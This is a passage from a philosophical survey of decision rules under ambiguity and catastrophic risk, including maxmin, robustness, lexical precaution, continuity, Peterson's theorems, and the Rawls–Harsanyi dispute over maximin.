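Ranges of probabilities can also make a person avoid free information. Suppose a ticket has a utility of 60 if a fair coin has landed heads and −40 if tails. She knows the coin is fair, so she wants the ticket, which has an expected utility of 10. Next to the coin is a sealed box with a left light and a right light, exactly one of which is on. The probability that the left light is on could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the coin has no influence on which light is on.

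A friend who has seen both offers to tell her, before she decides about the ticket, whether they "match", meaning heads with left or tails with right. Let *q* be the chance that the left light is on. The chance of heads with left is 0.5*q*, and the chance of a match is 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5. So the chance of heads becomes *q* if he reports a match and 1 − *q* if he reports a mismatch.

Either answer turns a known chance of one half into a range from 0.1 to 0.9. The ticket's lowest expected utility falls to 60 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.9 = −30, so under maxmin she refuses it either way. She can foresee that listening to him will make her refuse a ticket now worth 10 to her, so she should be willing to pay anything less than 10 to keep him quiet.

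This can't happen to someone with a single probability. If she puts *q* at 0.5, she learns nothing about the coin from his answer and takes the ticket either way. If she puts *q* at 0.8, she takes the ticket after a match and refuses it after a mismatch, which raises her expected utility from 10 to 20.

Planning helps here as well. The plan of taking the ticket whatever he reports has an expected utility of 10 on every prior, so the information does no harm if she can hold herself to the plan. But once he has reported, maxmin gives her a reason to break it. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein had used problems of this kind to argue against ambiguity aversion. Nehring considers a blunter reply, that if the aversion is rational, perhaps choosing over time under ambiguity really is this difficult and theorists will have to accept it. That position is consistent, but it would not help a patient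 who was paying to avoid a test result.

### What maxmin is cautious about

An example with two boxes shows that maxmin expected utility isn't quite a rule for people who want to be safe if things go badly, though it sounds like one. Each box has two drawers. The person chooses a drawer without knowing which box she has, and she has no idea how likely each one is.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
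| Drawer A | 1% chance of 99,300, 99% chance of −1,000 | The same gamble |
| Drawer B | 2 for certain | 10 for certain |

Drawer A has an expected utility of 993 − 990 = 3 in either box, while the lowest expected utility of drawer B is 2. She therefore opens drawer A under maxmin and has a 99% chance of losing 1,000, although she could not have lost anything by opening drawer B. Someone who maximises expected utility would do the same only if she thought the chance of box 1 was above 7/8.

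A defender can correctly answer that these numbers are utilities, so they already include how much she would hate losing 1,000, and that anyone who maximised expected utility and knew she had box 1 would open drawer A. But the defender then concedes that maxmin guards only against the part of her uncertainty that she can't put a number on. When she knows the probabilities, she simply maximises expected utility. In the original gamble, she accepts if she knows that the chance of W is 0.95, even though U then happens one time in twenty. If she wants protection from U at known odds too, she needs a lower utility for U, or a rule that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

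### Robustness instead of aversion

Nehring agrees that people in her position shouldn't force themselves to pick a single probability, but he doesn't think they should try to avoid ambiguity either. He thinks they should look for a robust choice, meaning one that isn't arbitrary and gives due weight to each reasonable prior.

His example is a version of Pascal's wager with modest stakes. If God exists, a religious life is worth 9 and a secular one −10. If God does not exist, a religious life is worth −1 and a secular one 0. Blaise thinks any probability from 0 to 10 per cent that God exists is reasonable. The religious life has the higher expected value only when that probability is above 5 per cent, so some of the probabilities he considers reasonable favour a religious life and others a secular one. He chooses religion because he is drawn to the greater hope and security it offers.

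Then Nehring adds more than 20 jealous gods, with equally little evidence for each. Following the right faith is still worth 9, but following the wrong one is worth −11, slightly worse than a secular life. Blaise has no reason to prefer any faith, so he considers picking one at random. If one of the gods exists, a random choice among *m* faiths has an expected value of (9 − 11(*m* − 1))/*m* = −11 + 20/*m*. When *m* is above 20, this is below the −10 he would get from a secular life. A secular life is also better if there is no god, so it beats the random choice in every case. To choose a particular faith anyway, he would have to put more hope in one god than in any of the others.

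On this view, whether a choice is robust depends on what else is available. If a government bans all the faiths but one, the argument from symmetry no longer applies, and Blaise can't infer that he should still be secular. Nehring accepts that removing options Blaise didn't choose may therefore change what Blaise should do. The reckless gamble has a similar effect on minimax regret. Nehring's defence is that robustness is a quality of endorsing an act over a particular set of alternatives, not of the act itself.

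Nehring also gives a specific rule, though he suspects it is too simple. For each extreme prior, the decision maker rescales the expected utilities so that the best available act scores 1 and the worst scores 0. She then picks the choice whose lowest score is highest. In the gamble, accepting scores 0 if the chance of W is 0.5 and 1 if it is 0.99, and declining scores the reverse. Under this rule, she therefore tosses a fair coin.

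This is hard to accept when wrongly taking the gamble loses 450 in expected utility and wrongly declining it loses 89. If she minimised her largest shortfall in expected utility instead, she would take the gamble with a probability of only 0.165. Nehring replies that if the difference in stakes convinces her to decline, she should record that as a preference, which amounts to narrowing her set of priors. But she may be convinced because U is so bad, without having changed her mind about how likely it is.

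In robust satisficing, which analysts use in long-term planning, the planner sets a level of performance that counts as good enough, then looks for an act that reaches it in as many plausible cases as possible. Suppose the person would tolerate any expected utility above −50. Declining always meets this standard, while accepting meets it only if the chance of W is above about 0.86, so she declines. If she instead needs an expected utility of at least 20, declining never meets the standard and accepting does when the chance of W is above about 0.93, so she accepts.

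In *Tough enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether this approach is plausible only because people tacitly treat the range of cases as a probability. They also ask why anyone should settle for good enough when a robust rule could still look for the best. The first worry arises in the gamble if she prefers an act because it succeeds over more of the range from 0.5 to 0.99, since she is then giving equal stretches of the range equal weight, much as Laplace's rule does with states.

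### Trade-offs first, caution second

After presenting some impossibility results about precaution, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) proposes combining two rules already described. The first step discards every act that is not E-admissible, so that each remaining act is best on at least one prior. The second applies maxmin expected utility to the remaining acts. Levi and others had studied this combination before. Stewart suggests that it gives a role to both weighing costs against benefits and taking precautions, without applying both at once.

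With only two options, the proposal gives the same result as maxmin alone. When the chance of W ranges from 0.5 to 0.99, the first step eliminates neither accepting nor declining, and she then declines. The proposal makes a difference when there is a third option. Suppose she may take at most one of Elga's bets.

| Option | Value if the chance is 0.1 | Value if the chance is 0.8 | Best on some prior? |
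|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $12.50 | −$5 | Yes, below 0.5 |
| Bet B | −$7.50 | $10 | Yes, above 0.5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | No |

Under maxmin she takes neither bet. Under the two-step rule she can't do this, because whatever the probability, at least one of the bets is worth $2.50 or more, so taking neither is never best. She takes A instead because its lowest value is higher than B's.

In the rule's favor, it keeps her from picking an act that is second-best whatever the odds turn out to be. But taking neither bet is a sensible compromise for someone who doesn't know which bet is the good one, and the case for it grows with the stakes. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, the rule would still forbid taking neither bet and require her to take one whose expected value could be as low as −$5,000.

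Stewart acknowledges that some people will object to any strict order of steps because they think a vast gain in security should be worth some sacrifice elsewhere. He doubts that anyone has yet stated such a view precisely. Ellsberg's formula is at least a candidate, because it trades security for expected value at a fixed rate. If her best estimate is 0.5, bet A scores 2.5ρ − 5(1 − ρ), where ρ is her confidence in that estimate, so she takes the bet only if ρ is above two thirds.

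Paul Bartha and his coauthors also use a strict order, but reverse it. They would have her first avoid catastrophe, then maximise expected utility among the remaining acts. If U counts as a catastrophe, she would decline the gamble even at a known chance of 0.99.

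## Can an outcome be so bad that no prize justifies risking it?

Someone who puts avoiding catastrophe first, as Bartha and his coauthors propose, would refuse the gamble at any probability of W below 1, so the unknown odds don't make her decision harder. Philosophers disagree about whether such a refusal can be rational.

### The continuity axiom

Her refusal violates continuity, one of the four conditions from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. (Milnor's condition of the same name, about tables whose utilities converge, is a different one.) Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that for some probability *p*, above 0 and below 1, she is indifferent between

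B for certain, and a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and C with probability 1 − *p*

In the gamble, this means that some chance of W makes accepting exactly as good as S. With utilities of 100, 0 and −1,000, that chance is 10/11, but the axiom requires only that such a chance exists.

A person can break the axiom without refusing the gamble at all odds. Someone who accepted it at every chance of W, however small, would also break the axiom, because she would have no point of indifference either. The person who always refuses must hold that the gamble is worse than S for every *p* below 1. Her ranking therefore reverses only when *p* reaches 1. At a chance of 0.999999 she thinks accepting is worse than S, but at a chance of 1 accepting just means getting W, which she prefers to S.

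### Risking everything for a dollar

The best-known examples against continuity involve a tiny prize. In 2001 the philosopher Larry Temkin described someone who earns over $1 million a year and could earn one dollar more, at some risk of ending up with no income. Temkin thought that no chance of the extra dollar, however large, was worth any risk of losing everything. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* gives a social version, in which a planner could add one minute of happy life for one person to an already fantastic future, at some risk of human extinction.

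If the extra dollar has a utility of 0.001 and U is still −1,000, the break-even probability is about 0.999999. A person who maximises expected utility would risk U for the dollar whenever the chance of U was below about one in a million. Anyone who shares Temkin's intuition thinks she should refuse even at those odds.

Refusing a wonderful prize however small the risk is much harder to defend. A person who does so must hold that neither W nor something a thousand times better could make up for a one in a trillion chance of U. Stefánsson takes seriously the refusal to risk catastrophe for a small gain, but he finds this wider refusal "too extreme". Someone can think a dollar too little to justify any risk of ruin without thinking the same of a cure for cancer.

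A common objection to both refusals is that people take such risks all the time. Someone who has dropped a £5 note will cross the road again to pick it up, despite a small chance that a car will kill her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that this shows only that people take these risks, not that refusing them would be irrational, and continuity is meant to apply to every rational person. Their answer seems right, but it is little help to someone who claims that she would never risk her life for a small gain and yet crosses the road for one. She would have to either say that the danger didn't occur to her or change her habits.

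Repeated refusals pose a harder problem. Suppose someone offers her a dollar a million times, each time with a one in a trillion chance of ruin. If she always refuses, she gives up $1 million to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a choice can be reasonable in a single case even if it would be irrational as a general policy. This reply works fairly well for someone who refuses to risk ruin only when the gain is small. If she can see all the offers coming, she can accept them as a package, because $1 million is not a small gain. Someone who refuses to risk ruin for any gain would have to turn down the package too.

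### From small losses to disaster

Temkin noticed that the refusal to risk everything for a dollar conflicts with other things most people believe. His example is a list of incomes that falls from over $1 million to nothing, one dollar at a time. Between neighbouring incomes, continuity seems obviously right, since a large enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a small chance of losing one. He argued that continuity for these small steps, together with transitivity and substitution, implies continuity for the whole drop. Substitution says that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize or lottery leaves the whole lottery equally good.

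His proof was seriously flawed because it assumed that every outcome has a numerical utility and that a lottery's value is its expected utility. These assumptions already imply continuity in every case, since any number between two others is a weighted average of them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a proof that does not use these assumptions.

Take five outcomes, *a* to *e*, each worse than the one before. Let *b* be the status quo S, let *a* be slightly better, and let *e* be U. A realistic list would need many more steps, but the proof is the same for a list of any length.

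1. By continuity, *b* is as good as a lottery that yields *a* with probability *p* and otherwise *c*.
2. Likewise, *c* is as good as a lottery that yields *b* with probability *p*′ and otherwise *d*.
3. And *d* is as good as a lottery that yields *c* with probability *p*″ and otherwise *e*.
4. By substitution, she can replace *d* in step 2 with the lottery in step 3. By transitivity, *c* is as good as the result, which carries some risk of *e*.
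5. She can then replace *c* in step 1 with the lottery from step 4. By transitivity again, *b* is as good as the result.

The final lottery yields *e* with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*′)(1 − *p*″), which is above zero because *p*, *p*′ and *p*″ are all below 1. If they are all 0.9, she gets *a* with probability 0.9, *b* with probability 0.09, *c* with probability 0.009 and *e* with probability 0.001. So she must regard a lottery with a one in 1,000 chance of U as no worse than S, even though its best outcome is only a slight improvement.

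The continuity axiom calls for a simple lottery between *a* and *e* with nothing in between, and this is not quite that. Stefánsson reports that Jensen (2012) derived the axiom itself using independence, the principle that a person comparing two lotteries can ignore whatever they have in common. In the example, independence lets us cancel the leftover chances of *b* and *c*, which makes *b* as good as a lottery with a 1 in 820 chance of *e* and otherwise *a*. If she is indifferent at a probability of 0.9 each time, each step down is nine times as large as the one above it, so the four steps are in the proportions 1, 9, 81 and 729, which add up to 820.

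If she minded every lost dollar equally, as in a literal reading of Temkin's list, each probability would be one half. By the same calculation, she would then give up a certain $999,999 for a lottery that pays $1 million but has a one in a million chance of paying nothing.

### Stefánsson's version

Stefánsson thinks there are separate reasons to reject the independence axiom, so he looked for a proof that uses neither it nor the substitution principle. He considers a person who, when there is no risk, wants as much as possible of something continuous, such as lifetime income. Instead of substitution, he assumes a principle he calls downward trade-off. Suppose a lottery yields either a good outcome or a bad one. Under this principle, if the bad outcome becomes one step worse, some higher probability of the good outcome, still below 1, makes up for the change.

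The proof takes fewer steps. By continuity, *b* is as good as a lottery between *a* and *c*. By downward trade-off, that lottery is as good as one between *a* and *d*, which is as good as one between *a* and *e*. By transitivity, *b* is as good as the last lottery. If the steps have the sizes given above and the person maximises expected utility, the required chance of *a* rises from 0.9 to about 0.989 and then to about 0.9988. Stefánsson's argument requires only that some such chance exists at each step.

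This covers prizes one step above the status quo. To cover larger prizes, and so reach the full axiom, he adds an upward trade-off principle, which says that a change in the probability can also offset a one-step improvement in the good outcome. Someone who cares about income would find it hard to reject either principle, because probabilities can be divided so finely. If she thinks she can compensate for the loss of a dollar at one point on the list, she needs a reason to think that she can't do so one dollar further down.

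### Ways out of the argument

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz regard giving up transitivity as a desperate measure, although Temkin gave the impression that transitivity was the problem. They consider three other ways to resist the conclusion.

A person can deny that small steps lead from S to U. If U is infinitely worse than S, or worse in a respect that takes priority over all others, then at least one step between them must be huge. This is plausible when U is death, since death does not come in degrees. It is less plausible for income, since losing any single dollar does not seem infinitely bad. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that income stands in for many things, including food, housing and travel. Some of these matter more than others, but none seems to have absolute priority.

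She can also reject substitution, and Allais gave a good reason to do so. Someone who values safety may think a sure $1,000 is as good as a 90 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose she gets whichever she chooses only if a fair coin lands heads. She can't be safe either way, so she may well prefer the chance of $3,000. But this reason depends on a large gap between winning $3,000 and winning nothing. In a second version of their proof, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz substitute only lotteries between close neighbours, where safety matters much less.

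They also show that she reaches the same conclusion without substitution if small-step continuity covers lotteries as well as outcomes. Suppose *c* is slightly worse than *b*, and a lottery with some risk of *e* is as good as *c*. That lottery is then also only slightly worse than *b*. By continuity, *b* is as good as some chance of *a* combined with a chance of that lottery, and this combination also includes some risk of *e*. Repeating this step extends the result to the top of the list.

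Arrhenius and Rabinowicz themselves reject small-step continuity. Somewhere on Temkin's list, the person's life goes from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. If she is just above that line, they think she may reasonably refuse a small gain that carries any risk of falling below it. Peter Vallentyne objected that the outcomes on either side of the line are almost the same, so giving the line so much importance would be irrational. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a person can care about whether her life is satisfactory at all, as well as about how much better one life is than another.

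Nobody can say which dollar makes the difference. They compare the argument to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet if we keep removing grains, we end up with a single grain, which is not a heap. Small-step continuity seems true for a similar reason, because we can't point to any step where it definitely fails. This explains well how the argument could go wrong, though it works best when the line marks something she has reason to care about, such as keeping her home. If the line is arbitrary, Vallentyne's objection seems stronger.

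Stefánsson instead draws the line at catastrophe. He applies small-step continuity and downward trade-off only to outcomes that are not catastrophic, so the chain stops before it reaches U. For catastrophic outcomes, he adds a principle that depends on the size of the prize. In his example, ten outcomes are numbered from worst to best, and only outcome 1 is a catastrophe. The person accepts some risk of outcome 1 if the prize is at least seven places above what she has now.

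| What she has now | Prizes for which she would accept some risk of outcome 1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome 2 | Outcomes 9 and 10 |
| Outcome 3 | Outcome 10 |
| Outcomes 4 to 9 | None |

Someone with this pattern of preferences can refuse Temkin's dollar at any odds and still accept the gamble with W at good enough odds, provided W is far enough above S. Stefánsson shows that his principles are consistent. He admits that counting places is a crude measure of distance, because the gaps between neighbouring outcomes may differ. Anyone who thinks that no prize justifies any risk of U would reject his last principle.

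### Two ways to model "never"

A person who would never accept a risk of U still has to choose when every option carries one. Giving U a utility of minus infinity doesn't help her rank those options, as Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A patient will die without treatment, and a doctor has three medicines that would cure him. Their chances of killing him are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should plainly use the third. But if death has a utility of minus infinity, all three medicines have the same expected utility as letting him die, because minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity.

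Likewise, accepting the gamble at a 0.99 chance of W is exactly as bad as accepting it at a 0.01 chance, and both are as bad as choosing U outright. If a disease already exposed the person to a tiny risk of U whether she accepted or declined, the two choices would be equally good at any odds, so a view meant to express extreme caution would permit either one.

The alternative is lexical priority, which uses two separate scales. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the version that Bartha and DesRoches proposed in 2021. Each act gets two scores:

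EU₁ = −(probability of catastrophe)

EU₂ = expected utility of the ordinary costs and benefits

The person chooses the act with the higher EU₁ and looks at EU₂ only to break a tie. The doctor's three medicines now score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on the first scale, and giving no medicine scores −1, so the third medicine ranks highest. The model satisfies every axiom of expected utility except continuity.

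If the chance of W is *p*, accepting the gamble has an EU₁ of −(1 − *p*) and declining has an EU₁ of 0. So she declines unless *p* is exactly 1, whatever W is worth. The lexical rule solves the problem of the unknown probability here, because she only needs to know that *p* is below 1. This works only because declining carries no risk of U. If declining could also lead to U, she would need to know which act made U less likely, and she would choose that act however small the difference.

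Bartha and DesRoches defend the model partly on the practical ground that people sometimes have to act when the probabilities and utilities are too vague for an ordinary calculation. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the model to cases with several possible catastrophes. Where the catastrophes are equally bad and can occur together, the person minimises the expected number of them. These are reasonable arguments for using the model as an approximation, but they don't show that U really is so bad that nothing could justify risking it.

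### Small differences with extreme effects

Under a lexical rule, someone who gives lives priority over headaches can't drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone. Smith considers letting her ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, say 0.00000002. If the chance of a fatal accident is 0.00000001, she may then drive.

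But the threshold makes her choice depend on how she lists the outcomes. Suppose she wants to give her friend a pill from a huge pile that contains ten poisoned ones. If she counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome with a probability of 0.00000001, she can ignore all ten. If she counts them as one outcome, poisoning, its probability is 0.0000001 and she can't ignore it. Laplace's rule has a similar weakness. Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal instead of those that are improbable.

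Drawing a sharp line between catastrophes and lesser harms causes another problem. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding early in the Covid-19 pandemic whether to impose a lockdown. Its experts agree on the largest number of patients who might need intensive care without one, and the government judges that the economic benefit of staying open outweighs that risk. Then an unreliable expert predicts one patient more, which brings the total to the number the government has classed as a catastrophe. Because there is some chance that he is right, the lexical rule now implies that no economic benefit could justify staying open.

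One extra patient can't matter that much to public policy. Even if that patient took the hospitals past their capacity, only one person would miss out on a bed. The government could reply that the line between an acceptable outcome and a catastrophe is vague, and that one more patient never crosses it. Stefánsson then asks us to imagine a long series of policies, each with one more patient than the one before and enough extra benefit to be better overall. By the end of the series, the number of patients is plainly catastrophic, so the first policy is better than the final one, and the government's preferences form a circle.

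An agent following the lexical rule could leave the cases near the line undecided, but it would still have to choose in them. If either option is permissible, it can still choose in a cycle, and if neither is, it has no permissible choice. The lexical rule therefore leads to huge effects from tiny differences, cycles, or paralysis.

Some catastrophes may have a sharp boundary. Stefánsson's example is human extinction, which seems different in kind from near-extinction. But the same problem arises with probabilities. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider's 2008 test run, such as the biochemist Otto Rössler, were almost certainly wrong about the black-hole disaster mentioned earlier, but Stefánsson doubts that anyone could justifiably be 100 per cent certain of it. If cancelling the test carried no risk of extinction, then under the lexical rule no scientific benefit could have justified going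 ahead. Ignoring negligible risks would help only until a small change in the evidence, such as one more professor dissenting, raised the probability above the threshold.

Stefánsson accepts that people who use the lexical model may do better in practice than people who try to calculate with numbers they don't have. I think his objection is also weaker against someone who treats U as all or nothing and faces a single gamble with a substantial chance of it. The objection is serious for anyone who wants a rule for all her choices, because nearly every choice carries some remote chance of disaster.

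### Peterson's impossibility theorems

In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that this kind of caution is incoherent as a rule for making decisions. He was criticizing the precautionary principle, the policy of guarding against a catastrophe before the danger is scientifically proven. He proved two theorems, and Stewart later showed that both hold on much weaker assumptions.

According to one version of the principle that Peterson considered, a person should prefer the act that is less likely to lead to catastrophe, and should be indifferent if both acts are equally likely to do so. This conflicts with a condition in his theorem that he calls covariance, which says that, other things equal, an act is better if its bad outcomes are less likely.

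| | State 1 (60%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act X | W | S | U |
| Act Y | S | W | U |

Both acts carry a 10 per cent chance of U, so by the second clause she should be indifferent between them. But they differ in the first two states, where X yields W in the more likely state and S in the other, and Y does the reverse. By covariance, she should prefer X, so she can't satisfy both covariance and the second clause.

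Peterson also assumed dominance and a complete ranking of the acts, but Stewart's proof uses neither. It also doesn't require that the person can compare the likelihoods of all events. Stewart's example has two catastrophes of different severity in place of W and S, but the reasoning is the same.

The theorem depends on the clause about equal risks, which a cautious person has no good reason to accept. Someone who cares above all about avoiding U can still prefer W to S when the danger is the same, and Stewart concedes in a footnote that defenders of precaution may want to appeal to other considerations in such cases. The lexical rule does this when it ranks X above Y, because the two tie at −0.1 on the first scale and X does better on the second. The rule satisfies covariance and the clause about unequal risks but violates the clause about equal risks, so the theorem does not apply to it.

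### Does precaution allow any trade-offs?

For the second theorem, Peterson dropped the clause about equal risks and weakened the other one. The person must now prefer the safer act only if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. He also replaced covariance with an Archimedean condition, which is related to continuity. Roughly, it says that if she becomes less likely to get the better of two ordinary outcomes, some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe exactly compensates for that loss.

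*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) adapts a numerical example from the philosopher Daniel Steel. A lottery has equal chances of +10, +5, −5 and −10, so its average is zero. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the lottery worse, and moving 10 percentage points from −10 to −5 brings the average back to zero. If −10 is the catastrophe, a lower chance of catastrophe has compensated for a lower chance of the best prize.

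Stewart needs much less than this exact balance. A single pair of acts with the same possible outcomes is enough, provided that one act is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe and choosing it is still acceptable. The running example contains such a pair for anyone who maximises expected utility.

| | Chance of U | Chance of S | Chance of W | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer act | 1% | 98% | 1% | −9 |
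| Riskier act | 2% | 1% | 97% | 77 |

Suppose that doubling the chance of U counts as a large enough difference. The precautionary condition then contradicts Stewart's condition, because the first rules out her choosing the riskier act and the second allows it, at least in some other pair like this one.

Boyer-Kassem objects that this result is no surprise. Peterson himself describes precaution as the idea that some outcomes are so bad that even enormous benefits don't justify the risk. The Archimedean condition says that ordinary benefits can compensate for changes in that risk. Anyone who accepts precaution in this sense has already rejected the condition, so the theorem gives her no new reason to think her view incoherent. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, points out that Boyer-Kassem does not dispute the logic of the proof, but the objection is to one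 of its premises, the Archimedean condition.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that the condition treats all outcomes as comparable, although people may be unable to weigh money against lives. Stewart's version largely avoids this problem because it requires only that an act be acceptable, not that it be at least as good as another, and a person can find two options acceptable without being able to compare them. The objection about the direct conflict still applies. Stewart thinks a condition about a single pair of acts is very hard to deny, but someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding U will deny it for every pair.

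Another objection is that Peterson's condition measures an act's danger only by its most likely fatal state. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a repair team has two plans for fixing a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose the first plan is fatal in one state with probability 0.2, and the second is fatal in four states with probability about 0.1 each. Under Peterson's condition, the team should choose the second plan because each of its fatal states is less likely than the first plan's, even though the second plan is about twice as likely to kill them overall. Stewart avoids this mistake by comparing the total probability of the catastrophic outcome.

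The lexical rule escapes this theorem too, because a person who follows it never accepts a greater chance of U in exchange for anything else. She takes the safer act in the table, and would still take it if the riskier act's chance of U were only 1.000001 per cent. People who find that absurd but still want to be cautious must allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, and Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved further results about how difficult it is to combine any such trade-offs with precaution. In one case he describes, a regulator may have to approve each of several chemicals when considering them separately but ban them when considering them together, even if they don't interact. The regulator could then apply the principle safely only by remembering every past decision and foreseeing every future one.

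## When is it reasonable to decide by the worst case alone?

Someone who rejects absolute priority may still think that the worst case should settle certain choices. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, defended maximin for one highly unusual choice and described the features that made the rule suitable there. A person who agrees with him can take chances with U in choices that lack those features.

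### Rawls's three conditions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what wealth, talents or beliefs they would have. He called this imaginary situation the original position. The choice fixes everyone's prospects for life, and nobody can renegotiate it. If people choose to maximise average welfare, most may do well, but some may lose basic liberties because others gain more from the loss. Rawls's principles guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate minimum of income and wealth.

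Rawls argued that people in this position should reason by maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists the three conditions under which he thought the rule rational:

- Insecure odds: the chooser has no basis for estimating the probabilities, or only a very shaky one.
- Little to gain: maximin guarantees her a result she can live with, and she cares relatively little about getting more.
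- Intolerable alternatives: her other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

His example is a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Under maximin, she makes decision 3, which guarantees her $500. This is sensible if $500 covers her needs and a $700 loss would leave her without a home. It is much less sensible if she could easily afford the loss.

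Rawls said that maximin is clearly "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty" (quoted in Mandle 2015, *Maximin rule of choice*). In his counterexample, one option pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, maximin leads a person to give up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee 0.001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the safe option is still right if she needs that 0.001 to save her life.

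Rawls later decided that insecure odds mattered least of the three conditions. Similarly, Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that risk avoidance is a better basis for worst-case reasoning than ambiguity aversion. The running example shows why the odds might matter little. Suppose W is worth only 1, while S is still 0 and U is −1,000. The break-even probability of W is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. When there is little to gain and much to lose, almost any probability leads to the same choice, so she can decline without knowing which one is right.

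### The job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin irrational even for Rawls's purpose. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but to take it she has to fly there the next day, and the plane might crash. The Chicago job is W, the New York job is S, and dying in a crash is U. Under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe the plane is and however much she wants to go. By the same reasoning she could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

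Harsanyi's basic objection is that someone who decides by the worst case alone lets an unlikely misfortune entirely determine her behavior, no matter how low a probability she gives it. Savage's ladder example led to the same objection.

A follower of Rawls can reply that the job example lacks two of the three conditions. Accident records give the New Yorker good evidence about the odds, and she has a lot to gain because the job she is sure of is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this kind of reply, arguing that a rule can be irrational in most circumstances but not all. It adds that people in the original position needn't be timid. Even someone who loves risk should protect her liberties there, because a person born into a repressive society may never get the chance to gamble.

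This is a good reply to the example, but Harsanyi had a more general argument. He agreed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when it gives about as much expected utility as the best available choice. When the two rules diverge sharply, he thought it was always reasonable to maximise expected utility instead. The case where W is worth 1 fits his description. There, a person who follows maximin chooses differently from one who maximises expected utility only if the chance of W is above 0.999, and even then she loses at most 1 by declining. Rawls's followers can accept this and still decline, but then the real reason for declining is the size of the stakes, and maximin is a convenient shortcut.

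Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Like Savage, he inferred them from a person's choices between bets, and he thought a person who follows maximin treats the worst case as certain, or nearly so.

Refusing the gamble once doesn't imply that she assigns an extreme probability to winning, since any chance of winning W below 10/11 would explain it. She needs an extreme probability only if she keeps refusing as W grows. To justify refusing when W is 10,000, she would have to put the chance of winning below 1/11, and when W is one million, below about one in 1,000. She avoids this pattern if she follows Rawls's conditions, because they stop supporting maximin once the prize is something she really wants.

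Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed most about the original position. Harsanyi had published a similar thought experiment in 1953, in which a person assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone in society and maximises her expected utility. She therefore prefers the society with the higher average utility. Suppose one society gives three people utilities of 10, 10 and 10, and another gives them 40, 30 and 5. She chooses the second, but under maximin she would choose the first.

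The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes relying on equal chances as reckless when so much is at stake. Harsanyi could answer that the utilities already include the stakes. If the worst-off person in the second society were a slave, the right figure for her might be −1,000 instead of 5, and the average would favor the first society. This answer seems right if people behind the veil can compare slavery with wealth on a single scale, but Rawls doubted that such comparisons were possible.

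Harsanyi and Rawls later also argued about how to share goods. Harsanyi describes a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. If the doctor follows maximin and always favors whoever is worse off, the cancer patient gets the drug. Rawls replied that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society. Harsanyi answered that a health system faces the same problem with hundreds of thousands of patients.

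But the doctor knows what each patient would gain, so this is not a choice under ignorance. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that maximin as a standard of fair shares and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". The antibiotic example could refute maximin as a standard of fair shares without refuting it as a rule for uncertain choices.

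### Do the conditions single out maximin?

Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, doubts that maximin follows even when a choice meets all three conditions. Unreliable probabilities are a reason not to calculate expected utilities, but they don't favor maximin over maximax, which doesn't require probabilities either. The case for maximin has to come from how the outcomes compare.

Hubin finds in Rawls what he calls a quasi-dominance argument. One act quasi-dominates another if it is at least roughly as good in every state and vastly better in some state. Rawls's table lists money, and someone who cares little about money above $500 might value the same results like this:

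| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

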